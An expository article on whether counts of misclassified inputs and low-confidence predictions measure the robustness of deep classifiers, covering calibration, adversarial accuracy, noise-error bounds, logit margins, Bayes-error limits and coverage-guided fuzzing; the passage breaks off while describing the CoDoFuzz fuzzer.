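# Misclassified inputs and low-confidence predictions as measures of robustness in deep classifiers

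## What is counted and what robustness means

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. In the loosest sense, a classifier is robust if it still gives correct answers when its inputs are disturbed or differ from its training data. Researchers often judge robustness by counting the test inputs that the classifier gets wrong and those it classifies with low confidence, meaning that it assigns even the top class only a modest probability. On an ordinary test set, neither count involves changing the inputs, so it is an open question how much either reveals about robustness.

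### From an input to a prediction

The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the confidence is the softmax probability of that class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) set out this convention, and most later work follows it.

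Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.844.

These numbers have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Developers can also change the confidence without changing the predictions by dividing every logit by a positive number, called the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the network's confidence on the cat picture rises to 0.98, and at a temperature of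 2 it falls to 0.63. The network predicts "cat" in both cases because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

### The two counts

A misclassified input is one whose predicted class differs from its recorded label. A low-confidence prediction is one whose confidence falls below a threshold τ, whether it is right or wrong. For example, if τ is 0.9, a picture classified as "cat" with confidence below 0.9 counts as a low-confidence prediction, and it is also misclassified if its label is "dog".

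Counting errors requires a label for every input. Labelling takes human effort, and some labels are wrong, so an error is strictly a disagreement between the prediction and the recorded label. Counting low-confidence predictions requires only the model's output and a chosen value for τ. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024) point out in *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* that the largest of K probabilities cannot be smaller than 1/K. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags no predictions on a two-class task but may flag many on a task with 1,000 classes.

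Unlike a rate, a count also grows with the number of inputs. Fifty errors give an error rate of 5% on 1,000 inputs but 0.5% on 10,000. This matters when researchers score generated test suites by their number of errors, since the suites may differ in size. An error rate estimates how often the model errs on a kind of data when the inputs are drawn at random from that data, but not when they are picked for being difficult.

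### Other ways to measure doubt

Predictive entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest:

H(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the cat picture, it is 0.52 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.10. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both give a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

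The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, which is 2 for the cat picture. It determines the ratio of the top two probabilities, so "cat" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "dog". With only two classes, it also determines the confidence, which is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)).

Unlike the logit margin, the input margin bears directly on robustness. It is the smallest change to an input, in a stated distance, that changes the predicted class. Measuring it requires a search for every input, whereas the logit margin comes with the prediction. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model "margin-consistent" if the two margins rank all inputs in the same order. The paper measures how close a model comes to this with the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In a margin-consistent model, the inputs with the smallest logit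 margins are the easiest to flip. The softmax formula does not guarantee that a model is margin-consistent.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

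Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested several generations of image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its calibration error was only 0.038.

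The low-confidence count partly measures calibration, because an underconfident model tends to put more of its correct predictions below a fixed threshold than a calibrated model of equal accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks built to resist attack are significantly underconfident, so the count may penalise the models that best resist attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) leaves class probabilities out of its measure of prediction stability because models differ too much in calibration.

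The AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, so it does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Here, the positive cases are correct predictions and the score is confidence. If three correct predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.6, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Confidence can rank predictions well even when its values are misleading. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93, but the wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 80%.

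### Four properties that share a name

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) calls robustness an overloaded term, which researchers use for plain accuracy on held-out test data, accuracy on altered inputs, generalisation across domains and resistance to attack. According to Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) in *Lost in Vagueness*, one international technical report defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No test could establish this. They propose that anyone claiming robustness state what must remain stable ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what"). The vagueness has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without naming a metric or a threshold.

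The table separates four properties. In it, f is the classifier, D is the distribution of the training data and the ordinary test data, x is an input, and y is its correct class.

| Property | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Pr(f(x) = y), with (x, y) from D | Nothing |
| Corruption robustness | Average over corruptions c of Pr(f(c(x)) = y), with (x, y) from D | Random or everyday damage to the input |
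| Adversarial accuracy | Pr(f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε), with (x, y) from D | The worst small perturbation of each input |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Pr(f(x) = y), with (x, y) from D′, where D′ differs from D | The source of the data |

Clean accuracy is one minus the error rate on unmodified inputs, so counting errors on an ordinary test set gives the same information as reporting clean accuracy.

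Corruption robustness is a classifier's average-case performance on corrupted inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard test for it, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They also distinguish the accuracy that remains after corruption from the accuracy lost. A model that falls from 95% to 80% remains more accurate than one that falls from 85% to 78%, but it loses 15 percentage points rather than 7. Which model counts as more robust therefore depends on whether a study reports the remaining accuracy or the loss.

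Adversarial accuracy measures worst-case performance. An input passes only if the model classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation makes the prediction wrong. The formula in the table follows Croce and colleagues, who let an attacker choose a separate perturbation for every input. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the probability, which, read literally, means one perturbation shared by all inputs, a much weaker attack. Computing the exact figure is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks instead. A stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound. Adversarial accuracy can be much lower than clean accuracy. The network that led the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 in March 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23%, but its adversarial accuracy was at most 66.56% against attacks that could change each colour value by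 up to 8 steps out of 255.

The line between corruption and distribution shift is less settled. Drenkow and colleagues treat a corrupted image as a rare draw from the original distribution, and a shift as a change in the distribution. For a street-sign classifier, a snowstorm in Florida is a corruption, while moving to a country with different signs is a shift. Hekler and colleagues, by contrast, call ImageNet-C a synthetic distribution shift. The choice of label matters less than which changes were tested. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence obtained under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other.

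Some measures drop the correct class altogether. Label stability is the share of mild, fixed perturbations of an input that leave the predicted class unchanged:

stability(x) = share of perturbations e for which f(e(x)) = f(x)

This needs no labels, and a wrong prediction can be perfectly stable.

Some papers also use "robustness" for measures that don't involve perturbing inputs. George, Barrera and Nelson (2020), in *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute a "robustness" score as a generalised mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct classes. The exponent of −2/3 makes the score very sensitive to probabilities near zero, so it describes how badly the model's probabilities fail on unmodified inputs. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, perturb the model instead, measuring how far its learned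 probability distribution could move before a given prediction changed. They contrast this with uncertainty, an estimate of how much doubt there actually is. In their tests, neither measure was consistently better at identifying unreliable predictions, and a combination of the two usually did at least as well as either alone. This suggests that robustness in this sense and uncertainty are distinct quantities, but the result may not carry over to deep networks because the tests used simple classifiers on tables of discrete features.

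### The case for counting

The simplest argument for counting misclassified inputs and low-confidence predictions is that it takes little compute, because each input passes through the network only once. Running all of ImageNet-C requires 75 altered copies of every image, or 3.75 million passes for the 50,000 validation images, and measuring adversarial accuracy requires a separate search around each input.

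A model that mislabels an undamaged photograph has already made the kind of error that robustness is supposed to prevent. This also counts as a failure under the adversarial formula, which allows a perturbation of zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat every misclassified test input as revealing a fault. They argue that a correct prediction with low confidence is also a good test case, because it can show where the model is liable to fail.

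That second argument depends on the geometry of the decision boundary between two classes, which is the set of inputs at which their logits tie for the top. On the boundary, the logit margin is zero and the confidence is at most 0.5. Because a network's outputs normally change continuously with its input, predictions very close to the boundary must have small logit margins. *RAT* (2025) states the intuition that inputs near the boundary should have less confidence than inputs far from it, and reports that misclassified inputs lay closer to the boundary than correct ones across several networks and datasets. Using low confidence as a sign of fragility requires the reverse inference, from a small logit margin to a short distance, which holds only under assumptions about how steeply the logits change. A correct prediction does not guarantee that an input is far from the boundary either. *Understanding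 Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) describes "weak points", images that a network may classify correctly although a slight change can turn the prediction into an error.

### Two models on 1,000 inputs

Each prediction is either right or wrong and has either high or low confidence, which gives four cells. The number of misclassified inputs and the number of low-confidence predictions are each only a sum of two of those cells. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 labelled inputs with the same fixed confidence threshold.

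| | Right and confident | Right and unsure | Wrong and confident | Wrong and unsure | Errors | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 940 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Model B | 850 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 140 |

A does better on both counts, with 50 errors against B's 70 and 15 low-confidence predictions against 140. But if the operator sends every low-confidence prediction to a person and accepts the rest, B's accepted predictions are more accurate. The operator accepts 985 predictions from A, of which 45 (4.6%) are wrong, and 860 from B, of which 10 (1.2%) are wrong. This is because 60 of B's 70 errors are low-confidence predictions, compared with only 5 of A's 50. However, people must also check 80 correct predictions from B, compared with 10 from A. Which model is preferable depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an undetected error does.

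The comparison is a little unfair to A, because the shared threshold rejects 1.5% of A's predictions and 14% of B's. Detavernier and De Bock deal with this by rejecting predictions one at a time, least reliable first, and plotting the accuracy of those that remain. The table gives only one point on each model's curve. The four cells show only that, if A also rejected its 140 least confident predictions, the remaining 860 would contain between 0 and 45 errors.

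These counts determine even less about perturbed inputs. All of A's 950 correct predictions might stay correct under every perturbation of size ε, or none might, so A's adversarial accuracy could be anything from 0 to 95%, and B's anything from 0 to 93%. A's many confident predictions do not narrow that range by themselves, because in the early experiments that Drenkow and colleagues review, changes too small for people to see turned confidently correct predictions into confidently incorrect ones.

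## What can be proved about errors, confidence and distance to the decision boundary

Models A and B show that the error count and the low-confidence count barely constrain adversarial accuracy. Simple counterexamples show that these counts alone also need not be related to the distance between an input and the decision boundary. Some useful inequalities do relate them if we also know either how often the model errs on noisy copies of the input or how fast its logits change as the input changes.

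### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect a model's errors under random noise to its weakness against perturbations chosen to fool it. They consider noisy copies of a correctly classified image, made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n colour values. The model misclassifies a share μ of these copies. They assume that the noise never changes the correct class.

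Suppose first that the model is linear and has two classes, so that its decision boundary is flat and every point on the far side is an error. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If the boundary lies at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives

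d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away from the clean image.

The noisy copies lie much farther from the original input than the boundary does. The noise has n independent components of size about σ, so its typical length is σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this length is 5.54 when σ = 0.1. A linear model that fails on 1% of random changes of this length therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the input than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. Noisy copies lie so much farther away in high dimensions because almost all of a random vector runs parallel to the boundary.

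As the error rate in noise falls, the distance to the boundary grows only slowly. With σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the distance from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with σ = 0.6, the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away. Random testing can't confirm rates that low. If 1,000 noisy copies produce no errors, an error rate of 0.3% is still plausible, and for that rate at σ = 0.1 the formula gives a distance of 0.27 to an error.

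Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images fell close to the linear prediction, but individual images can depart from it. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that class found one at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

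### The isoperimetric bound

One result holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Among all error sets that the noise hits with probability μ, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the least probability mass close to it. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For μ below one half, Ford and colleagues use it in the form

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

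If a model misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance to an error for five networks and found it already close to the maximum that each network's error rate allows, so those networks could not have become much more robust around noisy images without also making fewer errors on them.

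However, the bound measures distance from the noisy copies, while most users care about distance from the clean image, and the two can differ greatly. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. The length of the noise varies little around 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate would again be 1%. The clean image would now be 5.71 away from the nearest error instead of 0.23, while a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away from one, as the inequality requires. The mathematics allows such a classifier. The reason to think real networks are different is the measured agreement with the linear formula.

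Ford and colleagues found one exception to the pattern, a network trained on adversarially perturbed MNIST images of handwritten digits. It withstood small perturbations, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Earlier work had found that this network seems to threshold its input, in effect rounding grey pixels to black or white. Thresholding protects against small changes to each pixel and makes the network far from linear.

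### Errors on clean data

In both results, μ is an error rate on noisy copies. Neither result applies to errors on unmodified test images, which are the errors people usually count.

A one-dimensional example shows why the clean count can't replace μ. Suppose every input of one class sits at −1 and every input of the other at +1. A classifier with its boundary at 0 makes no errors, and neither does one with its boundary at 0.99. But the inputs at +1 are a distance of 1 from the first boundary and 0.01 from the second. The error count is the same for both classifiers because the test data contain no inputs in the gap between the classes. Some theorems derive nearby errors from clean errors, but Ford and colleagues note that these typically concern "toy" distributions, because the proofs need a precise description of the data.

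Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, produced much the same situation with a deep network. They generated drawings of curves and trained the network on 66 million of them to tell whether each curve crossed itself. A program computed the labels, so there was no label noise. The network's accuracy on new drawings was 98.75%. An attack that moved each image by a distance of at most 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

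The clean errors tended to be on drawings that were hard to classify. Kindermans and Staats could change a curve gradually until its true label changed, so they could estimate how close each drawing was to the true boundary between the classes. About 53% of the misclassified drawings were very close to that boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings. The attack, by contrast, succeeded on almost any drawing, whether it was easy or hard to classify.

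Errors on noisy images were a better guide to robustness. When Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise to the training images, accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.84%. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument, although the benefit was much larger than they had found on photographs.

### How far the logits must move

The other approach to the boundary uses the logits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves an inequality that holds for any classifier and any perturbation. Let z be the logits of the original input, z′ the logits of the perturbed input, Δ = z′ − z the change, a the predicted class and γ the logit margin.

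Suppose that the perturbation flips the prediction from a to some other class b. Before the perturbation, b was behind a by at least γ. Afterwards it is level or ahead, so it must have gained at least γ on a:

γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ |Δ_b| + |Δ_a|

For two numbers, the sum of the absolute values is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of the squares. Changes in the other logits can only add to the total length of Δ, written ‖Δ‖. Therefore

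γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

In the earlier cat picture, with logits 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2, so a perturbation must move the logits by at least √2, or about 1.41, to change the class. Lowering "cat" by 1 and raising "dog" by 1 moves them by exactly √2 and produces a tie, so the bound is tight.

The inequality gives a necessary condition for a flip, but a large change in the logits need not cause one. Adding 10 to all three logits moves them by 17.3 but leaves both the prediction and the confidence unchanged.

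The logit margin γ gives a minimum distance between inputs only if there is a limit on how fast the logits can change. Suppose the logits change by at most L per unit of change in the input. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. A perturbation of size ε then changes the logits by at most Lε, and the input margin is at least γ/(√2 L). For the cat picture, this guarantees a distance of 0.14 if L is 10 and 0.0014 if L is 1,000.

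This protects inputs with a large margin, but it doesn't show that inputs with a small margin are fragile. Showing that requires a lower bound on how fast the margin shrinks. If the gap between the top two logits shrinks from γ to zero along some path, at a rate of at least s per unit of distance, the boundary is at most γ/s away. But if the logits barely change around an input, it can be far from any boundary even with a small margin, so a low-confidence prediction may be quite stable.

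In practice L may be far too large for the guarantee to be useful. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each feature by its size across a batch of inputs. It proves that, for every depth, there are weights that would not stretch distances on their own but still give a network whose Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. The proof uses two almost identical batches, one with exactly redundant features and the other with very nearly redundant ones. Repeated rescaling magnifies the tiny difference between them, so the guaranteed distance for such networks shrinks towards zero with depth. However, the theorem concerns specially chosen weights and the worst pair of batches, so it doesn't show that the boundary is close to any particular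 photograph in a trained network.

Kalita and Singh avoid L by measuring how far the logits move. They apply several mild perturbations, such as blur and a small rotation, to each calibration image and record √2 times the largest logit change for that image. With 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. A new image passes if its logit margin is above the threshold. If one of the perturbations flips an image that passed, the inequality implies that the image's own value is also above the threshold. A new image's value exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5% if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images.

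This test needs no labels and only one pass through the network for each new image. But the 5% is a share of all images, so the flip rate among those that pass the test could be higher. The guarantee covers only the perturbations used in calibration and images from the same source. It does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation. Wrong predictions can also pass the test as easily as correct ones.

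### When a stability check adds nothing

One way to look for wrong predictions is to perturb the input and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh use their inequality to ask when this check gives a user more information than the original output did. Whether the prediction changes depends on the logit margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. The check can therefore help only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of correct predictions that started with the same logits.

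Their condition for redundancy makes this exact. Suppose that, once the original logits z are known, the logit changes are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct. Then

P(correct | z, results of the stability check) = P(correct | z)

and no score that combines the logits with the results of the check can have a higher AUROC for finding errors than P(correct | z) has alone.

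A classifier might be correct on 90% of a large group of images with identical logits. If blurring flips 5% of the correct predictions and 5% of the wrong ones, a prediction that flips still has a 90% chance of being correct, so the user learns nothing from the check. If blurring flips 5% of the correct predictions but 40% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 53%. Kalita and Singh's measurements on unmodified images were close to the first case.

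They expect the condition to fail when something has corrupted the logits. An attacker can give a wrong prediction the same logits as a confident correct one, but the perturbation that produces them may be fragile. Blurring can destroy it, and the logits then change a lot.

Even when the condition holds, a stability check could improve on plain confidence, because the largest softmax probability may be a worse guide to correctness than P(correct | z), which makes the best possible use of all the logits. The condition also concerns only correctness. It does not cover whether a prediction stays the same when the image is blurred, which one can test directly by blurring the image.

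### Confidence and stability without robustness

Temperature is the clearest example of how confidence can change while robustness does not. For logits of 4, 1 and 0.5, the softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.93. At a temperature of 4, the logits become 1, 0.25 and 0.125, and the confidence drops to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.9, the prediction no longer counts as confident. But temperature never changes which class is predicted, so the decision boundaries, clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and every input margin stay the same.

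As the temperature rises, every confidence approaches 1/K, and as it falls towards zero, every confidence approaches 1, provided that no input has a tie for the top class. So for any threshold between 1/K and 1, some temperature makes the count of low-confidence predictions zero and another makes it equal to the size of the test set. A difference in this count between two models is therefore weak evidence of a difference in their robustness, unless something else has put their confidences on a common scale.

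Temperature scaling does not affect the flip inequality. A temperature of 4 reduces the margin from 3 to 0.75, but it also divides every logit change by 4. Distance depends on the ratio of the margin to the steepness, and the temperature cancels out of that ratio.

Stability can be just as misleading as confidence. Suppose a classifier ignores its input and always answers "cat", with a logit of 10 for "cat" and 0 for each of nine other classes. Its confidence is always 0.9996, so it makes no low-confidence predictions. It has no decision boundary, and no perturbation can change its answer, so every input has a label stability of 1 under Kalita and Singh's formula. If the ten classes are equally common, its clean and adversarial accuracy are both 10%, so it would get a perfect score on a measure based on the accuracy lost under attack. Counting errors detects this failure better than any measure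 of stability, because the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

### A large margin on a steep slope

The constant classifier is confident and stable. A classifier can also be confident and fragile. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a point can have as large a logit margin as one likes and still sit where the logits change as steeply as one likes. Their construction has two classes. The second logit is always 0. The first is A at the chosen point and falls by n for each unit of movement in one direction:

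first logit after moving a distance t = A − nt

The margin at the chosen point is A, and the two logits become equal at a distance of A/n from it. With A = 10, the output at the chosen point is the same whether n is 1 or 1,000, and the confidence is 0.99995, but the boundary is 10 units away in the first case and 0.01 units away in the second.

The theorem as stated guarantees only a steep slope, which is not enough to make a prediction fragile. With a slope of 1,000 and a margin of 1,000,000, the boundary is 1,000 units away. But the construction leaves A and n free, so one can fix the margin and raise the slope until the boundary is as close as desired. Asante and colleagues conclude that scores computed at a single point, such as the margin or the loss, can't establish that nearby points are safe, and the example with A = 10 supports this conclusion.

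This classifier has the same slope everywhere, so it is still margin-consistent. Margin consistency fails only if the slope varies enough from one input to another, and whether that happens in trained networks has to be tested by experiment. Comparing margins across two different models is riskier, because their slopes need not be related.

### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any they have seen. These networks combine the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with standard layers and pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

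As α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays inside a single region that extends to infinity, where each logit changes linearly with α. Unless the top two logits change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every input x if no two classes have the same linear part within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

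For example, suppose two classes have the logits 0.5α and 0.3α + 1 in the outer region. They tie at α = 5. At α = 10 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73, and at α = 50 the gap is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. With a temperature of 4, the confidence still reaches 0.9999, but at α = 185. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't exclude these inputs, because their confidence is high.

A prediction of this kind may also be far from any decision boundary. It would then pass both a stability test and a confidence test, even though the network was not trained on relevant data. When a dataset has drifted from the training data, few low-confidence predictions are therefore only weak evidence that the model is performing well.

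Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because colour values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also warns that people often overstate the scope of results in this area, and stresses that the theorem is about ReLU. For instance, a network that rescales its last hidden layer to a fixed length has bounded logits, so its confidence can't approach 1 as the input is scaled up. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence of a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples, approaches 1/K far from all of those examples.

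### Overlapping classes

So far low confidence has looked like a flaw or an accident of scale, but sometimes it is the correct answer. Suppose that, among blurry photographs of a certain kind, 60% show cats and 40% show dogs, and nothing in the image tells them apart. The right confidence for "cat" is 0.6, and no classifier can have an error rate below 40% on these photographs. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a whole distribution is the Bayes error:

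β = average over inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely class)

A classifier that gave these photographs a confidence of 0.99 would make just as many errors but fewer low-confidence predictions. It would therefore score better on the low-confidence count than the classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy.

Overlap also limits robustness. If two images of different classes are at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. Any classifier can give that point only one class, so at least one of the two images fails the test for adversarial accuracy at size ε.

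Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, turn this idea into limits on whole datasets. Under a strict definition, an input fails if the prediction conflicts with any label that could occur there. Every input with an uncertain label then fails. With K classes, the best guess at such an input is wrong at most 1 − 1/K of the time, so β is at most (1 − 1/K) times the share of uncertain inputs. Rearranging gives

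share of inputs that must fail ≥ β × K/(K − 1)

With ten classes and a Bayes error β of 4.5%, at least 5% of inputs must fail. Ordinary tests are more lenient because they compare each prediction with one recorded label. For those tests, the Bayes error alone implies only that adversarial accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

Zhang and Sun calculate a tighter limit for ordinary tests by spreading each class's distribution over the allowed perturbations and measuring how much the classes then overlap. On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution, the limit was 85.72% for perturbations of up to 0.15, and a network trained for robustness reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, they put the limit on certified accuracy at 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they cite, from 2023, was 62.84%. Certified accuracy counts an input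 only if a verification program proves that no allowed perturbation succeeds.

The limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 under changes of 2 steps is much less certain than the figure for Moons, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs and Zhang and Sun had to estimate it from samples. The limit may well be too low. The accuracy of the RobustBench leader described earlier fell from 92.23% to at most 66.56% under changes of 8 steps. If the attacks behind that result missed few errors, the limit would mean that nearly all of that drop came within the first 2 steps, which would be strange but not impossible.

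Researchers also disagree about how much the classes in real datasets overlap. Zhang and Sun acknowledge the view that they are well separated, but point out that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Overlap can't account for all fragility, because the first network Kindermans and Staats tested failed under attack on most of their curve drawings, which had exact labels.

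## Experiments that score generated test suites by errors and uncertainty

Software testers usually search for a network's errors more deliberately than by adding random noise. They alter inputs that the network classifies correctly, keep the altered copies that seem most useful, and count how many the network misclassifies. Many papers treat the suite with the most errors, or the most uncertain predictions, as the best test. Some also expect such a suite to make the network more robust, but that claim needs separate evidence.

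### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Fuzzing runs a program on many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer scores how much of the program's behaviour the inputs have exercised so far, and keeps the altered inputs that raise the score. For ordinary software, the score is often the share of the code that has run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which runs almost the same code on every input.

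Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, describe the procedure for image classifiers:

1. Collect test images that the network classifies correctly. These are the seeds, and they form a queue.
2. Take an image from the queue and alter it in a way that should preserve its label, for example by changing the brightness or adding blur or fog.
3. Run the network on the altered image and recompute the coverage score.
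4. If the network gets the altered image wrong, store it as a failure. If the network gets it right and the score has gone up, add it to the queue so that the fuzzer can alter it again. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty or the budget runs out, which in their experiments was after 15,000 rounds.

The network classifies every seed correctly, so the count excludes the ordinary test errors discussed earlier and covers only failures that the search found near those seeds. Some of these are false alarms, because an alteration can change an input so much that its original label no longer applies.

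### Neuron coverage and its critics

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the first coverage score for neural networks, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Even all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Later scores are finer, such as k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of values that each neuron took in training into k sections and counts how many of them the test inputs reach.

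Fuzzers can raise these coverage scores. *DeepHunter* (2018), the fuzzer on which much later work builds, raised one of the hardest to increase from 0.04% to 3.1% on the VGG-16 network. However, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between higher coverage and robustness, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats the criticism.

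*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) compares person detectors retrained on failures from tests with and without coverage guidance. Retraining improved robustness overall, but coverage guidance added no significant gain.

Vekariya and colleagues also found, when they compared seven coverage scores on four image datasets, that retraining on the failures helped by nearly the same amount whichever score had guided the search, but fuzzing times differed widely. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fuzzing took six and a half days with k-multisection coverage and about two hours with a score based on the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its class.

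### CoDoFuzz

Gupta and colleagues argue that neuron-based scores miss many failures because they measure each neuron separately, rather than how the neurons jointly determine the output. Their fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, uses only the predicted class and its confidence. They had noticed that a CIFAR-10 network made most of its correct predictions with high confidence, while the confidence of its errors varied widely. A search for outputs of every class and confidence level should therefore find many errors.

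CoDoFuzz sorts outputs into a grid with one row for each class and one column for each confidence bin. With ten bins, if the network classifies a picture of a ship as a "truck" with confidence 0.689, the picture goes in the "truck" row, in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7. Each cell has k places, and the fuzzer keeps an altered image only if its cell has a free one. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one input or, in a stricter version, the share of all places that are filled.

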